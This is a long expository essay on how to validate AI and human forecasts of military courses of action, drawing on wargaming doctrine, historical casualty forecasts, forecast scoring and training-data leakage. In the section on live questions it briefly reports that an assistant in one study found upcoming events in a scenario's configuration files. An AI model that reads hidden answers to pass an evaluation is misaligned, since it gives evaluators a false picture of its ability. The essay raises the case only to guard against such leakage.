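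One such use is an argument from a favourable case. In JANUS, a combat simulation, new weapons worked as advertised and nothing went wrong by accident. If a weapon failed even there, an analyst had reason to reject it, but success was no reason to buy it. A staff could use an optimistic COA predictor in the same way. If South fails in a simulation where Red has no drones, the staff can probably drop it, but a success would be weak evidence of how South would fare at a river that Red's drones are watching. The argument works only if someone has shown that the predictor's errors consistently favour the plan.

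Hodges also allowed the use of bad models as an aid to thinking. Users can gain insight only into such a model's assumptions, but using it may prompt them to learn something about the world. The fuel warning in the staff college wargame was useful in this way, whereas the same model's forecast of ship losses is useful only if it is accurate. The same software can therefore be good enough for one column of a worksheet and unfit for the next, and approving the whole product would hide the difference.

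### Which outputs anyone could validate

RAND researchers also asked when validating a predictive model is possible at all. Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?* (1992), set four conditions, which DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2020), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, restate:

1. People can observe and measure the situation.
2. Its causal structure stays the same over time.
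3. It also stays the same when conditions outside the model vary.
4. People can collect ample data for predictive tests.

DeCarolis and colleagues concluded that long-range energy models fail the first three conditions. A thirty-year forecast can be checked only after thirty years, when it is too late to use it for planning. Military forecasts have shorter horizons, but they vary greatly in how well they meet the conditions. The table applies the conditions to four things a COA predictor might report.

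| Condition | March times | Losses | Enemy's choice | Political escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Stable over time | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Unaffected by what the model omits | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Ample data | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No |

March times are the easiest predictions to validate when the march is unopposed. Any exercise can supply actual times for comparison, vehicles and roads change slowly, and a staff can record the rain and breakdowns that cause delays. Once Red shells the road, the forecast depends partly on the effects of the shelling.

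Losses are harder. Test firing can show what a shell does to a floating bridge, but the total in a battle also depends on facts that no model includes. The Office of Technology Assessment discusses 73 Easting, a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War. Although the battle was exceptionally well documented, nobody knew whether some Iraqi crews were sheltering in bunkers, unable to return fire at once, when the Americans attacked. Exercises provide more data, but with their own distortions. At the Army's National Training Center, units fired lasers instead of bullets, and smoke or dust blocked shots that would have killed in a battle.

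Some analysts would insist on a comparison with history. The Dupuy Institute has published the view that a combat model is valid only when it consistently reproduces success or failure, loss rates and rates of advance in several historical battles. Several are needed because modellers can adjust a model until it reproduces one war perfectly. That fit gives no confidence about the next war, and other models could probably fit the same war equally well.

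The enemy's choice fails for different reasons. Blue can see afterwards that Red left the tanks in place, but seldom learns what else Red considered. If Red's commanders discover that Blue's software predicts their tanks will stay at North, they have a reason to move them, and the pattern in the old data would no longer hold. A new commander or an order from the capital could have the same effect. Each battle provides only a few such choices.

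Predictions of political escalation are the hardest to validate. Governments conceal their intentions, alliances and leaders change, and nobody sees what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that suitable data on nuclear war between superpowers might be impossible to obtain. The four conditions may be somewhat too strict, since people who make hundreds of short-term political forecasts can build a record of skill. But that record would cover frequent kinds of event, and a staff worried about escalation usually fears a rare one.

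These differences matter because a predictor may combine all its outputs in one number. Suppose it calculates that the South crossing succeeds 80 per cent of the time if Red's tanks stay at North and 30 per cent of the time if they drive south. It also puts the chance that they stay at 80 per cent. The overall forecast is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

Engineers and gunners could roughly test the 80 and 30 per cent figures in exercises and on firing ranges, but nobody can use such tests to validate the estimated chance that the tanks will stay. If that chance is really 50 per cent, South's chance of success falls to 55 per cent, even if every calculation about bridges and shells is correct. *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) argues that validation is fairly straightforward with settled theory and reliable data, but that military planners often have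 neither. The predictor could at least show the commander the 80 and 30 per cent figures separately, so that the judgement about Red is visible.

### Why a predictor owes more evidence

The case for holding COA predictors to the standards of wargaming has four premises:

1. Many wargamers say that their games do not predict.
2. They still expect a good deal of a game before a commander relies on it, including suitable objectives, defensible data, an enemy who can win and an honest report.
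3. A COA predictor states what will probably happen.
4. Whoever makes the stronger claim owes the stronger evidence.

It follows that the makers of a predictor owe what the organisers of a wargame owe, together with evidence that its forecasts match outcomes.

The first premise describes doctrine better than practice, as the Gulf Strike game of 1990 showed. Only part of the second applies to software. The demands that concern the truth of a result still apply, but most of those about the players' experience don't. For example, Downes-Martin and colleagues want organisers to immerse the players in the scenario, which is impossible when a predictor runs alone, without players.

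A developer could reject the third premise by calling the product an aid to discussion. Hodges' reasoning allows this, and the developer would then need much less evidence. But the staff could no longer give a commander "70 per cent" as South's chance of success. The fourth premise seems hard to deny, though the amount of evidence should also depend on the stakes. A forecast of march times for a training exercise needs less evidence than a forecast used to decide whether to send two battalions across a defended river.

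### Has wargaming validated itself?

Developers could object, with considerable justification, that wargamers are holding software to a standard that wargames themselves have not met. Rubel wrote in 2006 that wargaming had no accepted criteria for telling a sound game from a flawed one, and that an amateur or a con artist could run an expensive and apparently successful game that was worthless. In *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, Banks (2025), academic director of the wargaming network at King's College London, still found no clear way to judge a game's value beyond intuition and the norms of the community. Banks points out that testing a cause scientifically takes strict controls and repeated runs. Most games have loose rules and few runs, so it is hard to show either that a result had the supposed cause or that it would hold elsewhere.

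The result of a single wargame can depend on luck. In one board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force badly beat a larger Blue fleet because Red rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, against odds of about 3,000 to one. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. After a thousand runs, the players would have recognised the result as a fluke, but organisers run most wargames only once.

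Institutions have done little to fill the gap. The US Government Accountability Office (2023), in *Defense Analysis*, found that the Department of Defense kept information on wargames in systems that did not share it, and that none of the five military services had set standard education or qualifications for wargamers. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (2023). The "validity standards" of wargaming are therefore handbooks, professional habits and debates among experienced people, with no certification test for games.

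This weakens any claim that a wargame gives the correct answer against which to mark a predictor. The software and the staff's game may agree and both be wrong. If they disagree about the same crossing under the same assumptions, at least one is wrong, which is useful to know but doesn't show which. The predictor must still be tested against the facts, because the accuracy of a 70 per cent forecast doesn't depend on how carefully people ran their games. In defence of wargaming, Banks suggests treating games as detailed explanations of single cases, as ways to discover how causes work together, or as frameworks for organising what people know, but none of these uses supports a bare probability.

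Software also has an advantage over wargames because it can repeat a case under controlled conditions with little effort. DeCarolis and colleagues argue that outsiders should be able to run a model themselves, because otherwise they can't find its programming errors, hidden value judgements or most sensitive assumptions. A developer who allowed this would offer more than most wargame organisers can. But repetition removes only the effects of chance. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up in different games. The findings were really comments by senior experts, and organisers tended to invite the same experts each time. Repeated runs of one language model have the same weakness, because they all come from a single source.

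A developer could still argue, more modestly, that if the staff would otherwise run a hurried game or none, a predictor need not be very accurate to be an improvement. That may well be right, but it is a claim about results, so someone would have to test it by giving the staff and the software the same cases, recording both answers in advance, and comparing them with outcomes that neither had seen.

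## Testing predictions against real outcomes

Analysts used formulas to predict battles long before language models existed, and researchers have since compared some of those predictions with what happened. Formulas and experts both predicted badly. Anyone who builds a system to predict courses of action faces the same problems: wars are few, records are incomplete, and nobody can observe how a rejected plan would have gone.

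### Lanchester's equations

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for how fast two forces destroy each other. In the version called the square law, every weapon can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

rate of Blue losses = r × R

rate of Red losses = b × B

Here B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red tanks, and b and r are the numbers of enemy tanks that one Blue or one Red tank destroys in an hour. Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the losses over the battle gives

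b × (B₀² − B²) = r × (R₀² − R²)

where B₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers. Suppose 50 Blue tanks fight 30 equally good Red tanks until Red has none left. Then b and r cancel, and Blue finishes with √(50² − 30²) = 40 tanks, having lost only 10.

The linear law describes crews who fire into an area without seeing their targets. A side with more tanks in that area gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels the advantage of having more guns. Equally good forces therefore lose tanks one for one, and Blue finishes with 20.

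The choice of law can change which plan looks best. Suppose a narrow bridge makes Blue send its tanks in two groups of 25, and Red destroys the first group before the second arrives. Under the square law, Red has about 17 tanks left when the second group arrives, and Blue ends the battle with about 19 tanks instead of the 40 it would have if all 50 attacked together. Under the linear law, Blue ends with 20 whether it splits the force or not. An analyst using the square law would tell the commander to wait until all 50 tanks could attack together, while an analyst using the linear law would see no reason to wait.

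Stymfal (2022) reports that analysts have widely used the square law as their default for large battles since a 1954 study found that it fitted the fighting on Iwo Jima. A proper test needs daily strengths and losses for both sides, but such records are very rare, as Bracken (1995) explained in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*. Bracken used a new database on the German offensive in the Ardennes in winter 1944–45, combined tanks, armoured carriers, artillery and troops into one measure of strength, and fitted four versions of the equations. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, refitted them to the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law matched the data.

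A second database covers Kursk, the huge tank battle of July 1943. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) used it for a similar test, and *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) examined both battles. For the Ardennes, a weighted measure of strength explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in losses, and the laws fit about equally well. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the forces actually fighting at Kursk each day, the linear law explained 62 per cent of the variation and the square law 29 per cent.

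These researchers could choose the values of b and r that best fitted losses they already knew. A planner has to choose both before the battle, so a real forecast would probably do worse. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) concludes that Lanchester's equations "failed." The institute has a rival method to promote, but the published fits largely support its conclusion. A predictor that uses these equations to calculate losses needs its own evidence that they suit the kind of battle it is predicting.

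### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

The rival method came from Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who built combat models from historical loss rates. In December 1990 he gave a congressional committee casualty estimates for a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) describes five scenarios, from an air campaign alone to a frontal assault, with casualty totals that he thought would probably be accurate to within 50 per cent. Others also published estimates, which the institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) compares. The table gives American casualties.

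| Forecaster | Method | Killed | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior defence officials, as reported in September 1990 | Reportedly computer models | Not given | 20,000–30,000 |
| Medical staff at Central Command | Not given | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Dupuy, scenarios with a ground attack | Model built on past battles | 564–2,068 | 2,422–11,290 |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | Loss rates from 1944, 1967 and 1973 | 1,000 in the milder case | 4,000–10,000 |
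| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | Combat model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Judgement of the two armies' quality | Under 1,000 | Not given |
| Actual result | | 148 | 615 |

The lowest predicted total in the table is nearly four times the actual total. The attackers' loss rate was less than a tenth of that in earlier mechanised offensives, so forecasters who relied on past wars were unlikely to come close. Mearsheimer used no formula and made the best forecast, but his figure of "under 1,000" American deaths would still have been right if six times as many had died. He also failed to foresee the long air campaign.

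Dupuy's result shows how hard it can be to say what a forecast was. The actual total fell within the range for the air campaign alone, 380 to 630, but the war included a ground attack. The range for scenarios with a ground attack began at 1,451, even after the 50 per cent allowance. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, credits Dupuy's group with a forecast of 3,337 casualties and considers it far more accurate than the Third Army's, which reached 20,000 in the first five days. A summary of the group's own forecasts gives 5,759 for its preferred scenario. Both figures are closer than the Army's, but the first is more than five times the actual total and the second more than nine times. The Dupuy Institute has nevertheless said that it likes to claim a correct prediction of casualty rates in this war. When a forecaster offers several scenarios,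 someone needs to record beforehand which one will be compared with the outcome.

Some of the error came from the inputs. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) reports that Dupuy's group assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops, but a later American survey found 336,000 in and near Kuwait. Bombing and desertion then left 200,000 to 220,000 to face the ground attack. Dupuy had also underestimated the coalition's superiority in fighting quality. A rerun with revised assumptions gave 70 Americans killed and 417 wounded in the ground war, far closer to the actual losses. But because Dupuy knew the result by then and the published account did not explain the calculation, the rerun doesn't show that the model would have worked with better intelligence.

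Epstein defended the other combat model by telling the Los Angeles Times (1991), "The Iraqis didn't resist." That may explain why the forecast failed. But if a forecast applies only when the enemy fights hard, the commander needs to know this beforehand, along with the chance that the enemy will not.

### A wargame of the invasion of Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of the opening of such a war. *The Wargame Before the War*, written for War on the Rocks by the game's director and two players about five days into the fighting, compared the game with real events. Several Russian movements matched closely. In both the game and the war, one Russian tank army bypassed Kharkiv to the north and headed for the bend of the Dnieper, and the fastest advance came out of Crimea. The Red player also held back much of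 Russia's firepower in the hope of a quick surrender. Russia did the same in the war, which surprised many observers.

The air war in the game went very differently from the real one. Red's players aimed all their early strikes at Ukraine's air force and air defences, and had practically wiped out the air force by the third day. In the real war, Russia launched about as many strikes in the first 24 hours but spread them over more kinds of target, and Ukrainian pilots were still flying about thirty sorties a day. The game got the result wrong even though its number of missiles was roughly right, partly because Red's players chose targets more sensibly than the Russians did.

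According to the published account of the game, almost everything that had happened in the war by then had either occurred in the game or come up in discussion. That test is easy to pass, because players discuss many things over four days. The Modern War Institute later published a stronger claim from the game's organisers, that the game had accurately predicted almost all of Russia's major combat movements in the first week. Nobody seems to have published a list of predictions before the invasion, and the people who scored the game had run or played it. Roads, rivers and the visible positions of Russian units also limited the possible routes, so other analysts might have predicted many of the same movements. The account's expectation that the Russian army would learn from its early mistakes and renew its advance proved wrong around Kyiv, where the army withdrew and had left the area by early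 April.

RAND researchers also reviewed their games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) found that the real Russian army had worse training and equipment than they had expected, and ran into supply problems very early. They had also assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO than it did for Ukraine, which may still be right. The war that RAND simulated has not happened, so the invasion of Ukraine could test only some of the games' assumptions.

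### One war is one draw

A prediction of a single war gives limited evidence about the predictor, even if it is perfectly recorded. Suppose one predictor gives the South crossing a 70 per cent chance of success, another gives it 40 per cent, and the staff initially trusts them equally. If the crossing succeeds, the staff should raise the probability that the first is the better predictor from 50 per cent to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64 per cent. This is a small gain in knowledge from an operation in which people may have died, and a failure at the next river could reverse it.

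One war can still discredit a forecast that leaves little room for error, as happened with Dupuy's forecast, which had a margin of 50 per cent. But showing that a forecaster is good takes many cases. Counting each battle of a war as a separate case adds less evidence than it seems to, because the battles share causes. For example, Iraqi soldiers who had deserted before the first battle were also missing from the second.

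Another problem is that a prediction can't be tested if the commander rejects the plan it assumes. Early estimates of Gulf War casualties very likely assumed a frontal attack into Kuwait by a single Army corps and a Marine force. Fear of those casualties helped persuade the Bush administration to approve a flanking attack with two corps. The estimate for the frontal attack may have been right, and it may even have saved lives by changing the plan, but nobody can check it. The change of plan doesn't excuse every forecast, though. In mid-February, long after the change, the Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in five days.

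A COA predictor's main purpose is to compare options, so the missing result of the option not chosen matters a great deal. If the brigade crosses at South and succeeds, crossing at North might have gone even better. More operations would not solve this, because each would show the result of only one plan. There are three partial remedies.

The closest substitute is an exercise in which instruments record positions, times and simulated hits. A brigade can cross at North one night and at South the next, so the staff sees both results. Crews learn from the first crossing, so half the units should start at South. The exercise can test forecasts of bridging and movement well, but forecasts of losses much less well.

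A staff can also score smaller predictions that it can check soon. Before the South crossing, the predictor could estimate the chance that the first boats land by 21:00, that a Red drone appears by 22:00, that Red's tanks have moved by midnight, and that the bridge is open by midnight. One night would provide four results instead of one, and the staff may learn which part of the forecast failed. The results are not independent, since fog could delay the engineers and ground the drone. A predictor could also do well on all four and still misjudge the battle on the far bank.

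A conditional forecast states what will happen if the commander chooses a given plan. The predictor records one for each option before the decision, and the staff then scores the forecast for the chosen plan and cancels the rest. Over many exercises this builds a record, but even an accurate record may not show that the predictor can judge a plan's effect. For example, if commanders build floating bridges mainly where enemy tanks are far away, those crossings will usually succeed. A predictor could correctly forecast the high success rate without determining whether the floating bridges helped.

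Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates this difference between conditional and causal forecasts with an American election. The economy may be worse after the Democrats win only because an already bad economy helped them win. One proposed solution is to make separate forecasts for every combination of relevant conditions, then compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for software. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works. A simpler method in an exercise is to toss a coin when the staff rates two plans about equal, so that the choice does not depend on where the enemy's tanks are.

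### Scoring a probability

Most researchers score probability forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that the crossing has a 70 per cent chance of success scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it succeeds and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it fails.

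Statisticians call the score a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70 per cent. If they claim 90 per cent to sound more confident, their expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that someone with no skill who always says 50 per cent also gets 0.25.

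Beating 0.25 is therefore a very low bar, and how low depends on the events. If crossings succeed 80 per cent of the time, a person who knows only this and always says 80 per cent scores

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

A predictor that scores 0.18 on the same crossings does better than 0.25 but worse than always predicting the base rate. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, compares scores with the base rate.

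To check calibration, a researcher groups forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. If 80 of 100 river crossings succeed, a forecaster who gives every crossing an 80 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing one. Suppose a second forecaster gives 80 of the crossings a 95 per cent chance, and 76 of them succeed, and gives the other 20 a 20 per cent chance, and four succeed. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.07 against 0.16, because these forecasts distinguish good crossings from bad ones, which is what a commander needs.

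Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two predictors takes a lot of data. Suppose one is right 73 per cent of the time and the other 68. With two independent samples, a researcher needs about 1,300 forecasts in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If both predictors answer the same questions, and one is right and the other wrong on 15 per cent of them, fewer than 500 questions are enough. Few armies have recorded even that many comparable operations.

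### Predicting the past from memory

Testers could quickly collect thousands of predictions by asking a language model who will win past battles, but a high score would not show how well it predicts future operations, because the model has probably read about those battles. For example, its training text includes many accounts of Egypt crossing the Suez Canal in 1973. Asked to predict that crossing, the model can give it a high probability because the training text usually reports that outcome, without assessing the water cannon, the bridges or the Israeli defences. It may then write a convincing analysis that leads to the answer it already had.

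This kind of leakage occurs in practice. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested models that forecast the economy from central-bank statements, comparing ordinary modern models with models whose training text stopped at fixed dates. The ordinary models recalled outcomes from after those dates. Telling a model to act as if it does not know the outcome does not reliably make it behave that way, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026).

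A safer test uses only events after the model's cut-off, the date when its training text ends. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that published cut-offs are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023, but when they told it the date was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It might have guessed the meeting's date from earlier news. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using only events after the model's release.

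Search tools can also reveal later events to a predictor. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. The search engine's ranking reflected what later became important. A predictor that searches a military archive could have the same fault if the archive's index dates from after the war. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and military histories mostly cover battles that armies fought, so a model could do well on "Will Red attack?" by always predicting yes.

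Another remedy is to disguise an old battle by changing the names and dates but keeping the ground, forces and weather. A model may still recognise a distinctive battle, such as a wide armoured sweep through the desert around an army dug in along a border. To check for this, the tester can ask the model to name the battle, and can compare the accuracy of its predictions with and without the disguise. A large drop with the disguise suggests that the model was relying on memory, though the disguise may also have removed useful information. Disguise works best for obscure battles, but these also have the worst records.

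Live questions, for which the predictor records its answer before the event happens, are the most reliable protection against it having already seen the outcome. Even then, testers must keep the answer out of the files the predictor can read. Price and colleagues discovered that their assistant had found the coming events in the scenario's configuration files. Live testing of military forecasts is slow in peacetime, but exercises take place every year and their outcomes are not in any training text.

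### Reading a validation claim

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) is a good paper on which to practise these checks. It describes two military language models and reports that one forecast geopolitical outcomes a year ahead with 73.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.4 per cent for human experts. It gives Brier scores of 0.176 for the model, 0.203 for the experts and 0.287 for GPT-4, and calls the model well calibrated because its score is below a "threshold" of 0.25.

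The risk of leakage, meaning that the test answers were in the training data, is enough by itself to set the accuracy figure aside. The test used 127 major strategic decisions from 1945 to 2020, and the training data included campaign histories from 1900 to 2026. Imanov and colleagues describe no step that removed the test decisions from the training text, so it could have included the outcome of each one. The human experts probably knew many of the outcomes as well. The paper's test of enemy behaviour has the same weakness. The model played the adversary in past conflicts such as the Korean War and the 1991 Gulf War, and earned points for doing what the real adversary had done.

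It is also unclear what the 127 cases were. Imanov and colleagues call them historical counterfactuals in the forecasting test, but elsewhere they describe 127 test cases, of which 89 are historical and 38 synthetic. Synthetic cases have no real outcomes, and neither do decisions that nobody took. If these are the same cases, somebody must have decided what the right answers were, and they don't explain how.

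A score below the 0.25 threshold doesn't establish calibration, because 0.25 is the score for always saying 50 per cent. If the events had happened in 78 per cent of the cases, a person who said 78 per cent every time would have scored 0.172 and beaten the model. The results table gives no base rate for comparison. Imanov and colleagues plot their forecasts in ten probability bands, which is the right way to examine calibration, but with 127 forecasts there is an average of only about 13 per band.

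Finally, the model's lead over the experts is about six cases out of 127. With independent samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, more than twice the lead. The reported figures can't be used to determine whether the model forecasts at all, though these problems don't show that it forecasts badly.

### How well AI forecasts world events

Better evidence comes from public contests in which AI systems and people predict events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and uses software to generate the rest from databases of prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically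 indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts for this with a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t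 Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers tend to have short time horizons. Market questions are also a doubtful test because a system can look up the current betting odds and copy them, which Paleka and colleagues call piggybacking on human forecasts.

A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the outdated human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. The choice of system matters, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the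 top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete.

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, but there is less evidence about how well they forecast war. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), a simple statistical formula with eleven inputs predicted conflict better than both language models tested. One was GPT-4o, which flagged only about one in seven of the cases it should have in Somalia. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but a COA predictor should still be compared with a similarly simple formula.

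Li and colleagues tested newer models on the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They wrote 42 questions with checkable answers about 11 moments in the war's first days, and gave the models only the news available at each moment. The models' reasoning was more reliable about economics and supplies than about political signals among several governments. At first the models predicted that the war would be contained quickly, but they shifted towards predicting a longer conflict as news arrived. The questions all concern one war, and Li and colleagues intended them for studying the models' reasoning, not as a benchmark.

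Most questions in these contests are about what will happen, but a commander needs to know what would happen under each plan. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark. They are also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can repeatedly reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This lets them observe the results of both options and measure how much less accurate a forecaster is when the question is about the effect of a decision. Wars are harder to predict than Freeciv, but the loss of accuracy may be similar in both.

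## Who decides what each move achieves

When a researcher reloads a saved position in Freeciv and changes one decision, the game's rules determine what follows. In a staff wargame, an adjudicator decides the outcome of each move. In a COA predictor, a formula, a simulator or a language model determines the outcome, perhaps dozens of times for a single forecast. An experiment published in October 2026 measured how often an AI adjudicator's rulings contradict one another.

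### How a move becomes a fact

At the South crossing, Red declares that its artillery will shell the floating bridge. The adjudicator works out what could happen and how likely each result is, for example a 30 per cent chance of no damage, a 50 per cent chance that two sections sink, and a 20 per cent chance that the whole bridge is destroyed. A die roll or the adjudicator's own choice then settles the result, and both sides must plan around it. If two sections sink, Blue has a bridge at 02:00 instead of midnight. The adjudicator also chooses what each side learns. If Red hears only that its shells landed near the river, it may spend more ammunition on a bridge it has already hit.

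Some games leave out chance. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) gives the example of a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a 25 per cent chance of hitting. An "expected value" rule always awards 25 hits, whereas dice would usually give between 17 and 33. The fixed figure makes two plans easier to compare, because luck doesn't affect the result, but it hides how a plan would fare with bad luck.

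When a language model simply narrates the battle, it sets the odds and draws the result in one step, so nobody can keep the random draw the same and see what a different adjudicator would have ruled.

### From Prussian tables to free umpires

From 1824, the Prussian army's wargame, Kriegsspiel, settled combat with tables and dice. Separate dice gave the effects of musket fire and artillery at different ranges, under good and bad conditions. The rules later grew to cover the smallest details of movement and contact. According to *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, many players began to exploit the rules to win instead of studying tactics. In an 1876 book, the Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed that umpires use their own expertise in place of the charts and tables.

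The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns, 2013) compares rigid adjudication to chess, where strict rules determine every result, and free adjudication to an art show, where the outcome depends on the judge's discernment. The college often uses free adjudication because no rulebook covers the questions that arise in its games about whole campaigns and national strategy.

Rigid adjudication is quick and treats both sides alike, but it cannot resolve a move that the rules don't cover, such as Red opening a dam upstream of the crossing. A free umpire can judge the effects of such a move, but free umpiring takes experienced people a great deal of time, and their opinions and biases affect the results. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator may change. This keeps some of the strengths of both methods, but it can be even slower than free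 umpiring because the staff must feed data into the rules and then discuss the result. The lead adjudicator's changes can also reintroduce bias.

Another solution is to involve more people. In a matrix game, a format invented by Chris Engle, a player argues that an action should succeed, opponents argue that it should fail, and a referee sets the odds before someone rolls the dice. Blue might argue that its jammers will blind Red's drone, and Red might reply that its scouts can also see the river from a ridge. The referee might then put Blue's chance of hiding the bridge at 40 per cent. The method works for almost any subject, but it takes up everyone's time, and an eloquent player may get better odds than the plan deserves.

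The wargame designer Tom Mouat often replaces the referee's figure with a group estimate. Participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their figures at the same time, and a small group uses the median. If four people say 10, 60, 65 and 70 per cent, the average is about 51 but the median is 62.5, so one extreme opinion has less influence. Mouat also records how far apart the estimates are, because disagreement among experts may be a finding in itself.

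How much the choice of method matters depends on the subject. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) describes a Naval War College meeting at which wargamers considered physical combat relatively easy to adjudicate but had much more trouble with reconnaissance and with signals meant to deter an enemy. No table shows how an information campaign changes public opinion, for instance, and one side may not notice a signal that the other thinks is obvious.

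In 2016, Turnitsa thought that software could help count losses, but that human staff would still have to interpret what the players' actions had achieved. Language models can now produce such interpretations. A predictor that uses a language model this way is using it as a free umpire, even if its developer doesn't use the term.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Stephen Downes-Martin, who later chaired the 2017 working group on the validity of wargames, argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that games about unfamiliar problems produce unreliable results for two main reasons. Organisers assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers when adjudicators are the dominant players, and organisers treat the players' decisions as the game's main product.

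Downes-Martin (2011), an earlier conference version also titled *Adjudication*, gives the reasoning. In ordinary tactical combat, the adjudicator can use physics and the statistics of many past actions to work out what could happen. Nobody has such statistics for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because there have been virtually no such wars. The adjudicators therefore have to decide how the world works before they can decide what happened in it. They often pick the result that will make the players face the sponsor's question, which requires them to guess what the players will do next. They also control what each side knows. Yet they understand the problem no better than the players do, and Downes-Martin asks why any expert advisers who understand it better aren't playing.

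One of the Cold War games discussed at the Naval War College meeting illustrates this power. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of games in which senior American officials played national leaders, and found that they rarely used nuclear weapons. In one exception, the team playing the Soviet Union wrote a contingency order for a pre-emptive strike, and the game went nuclear before the team had a chance to give the order. A participant in the meeting thought the controllers should have asked the team first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. Anyone who only counted the games that went nuclear would have attributed this one to the Soviet team.

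Downes-Martin's remedy is for analysts to study the adjudicators and their advisers as they study players, recording what these people believed and why they ruled as they did. Analysts should also examine the reasons for decisions more than the decisions themselves. The analysts of a nuclear wargame that the college ran in 2009 partly followed this advice. They compared the message each side meant to send with the message the other side received, but they did not collect the same information from the adjudicators.

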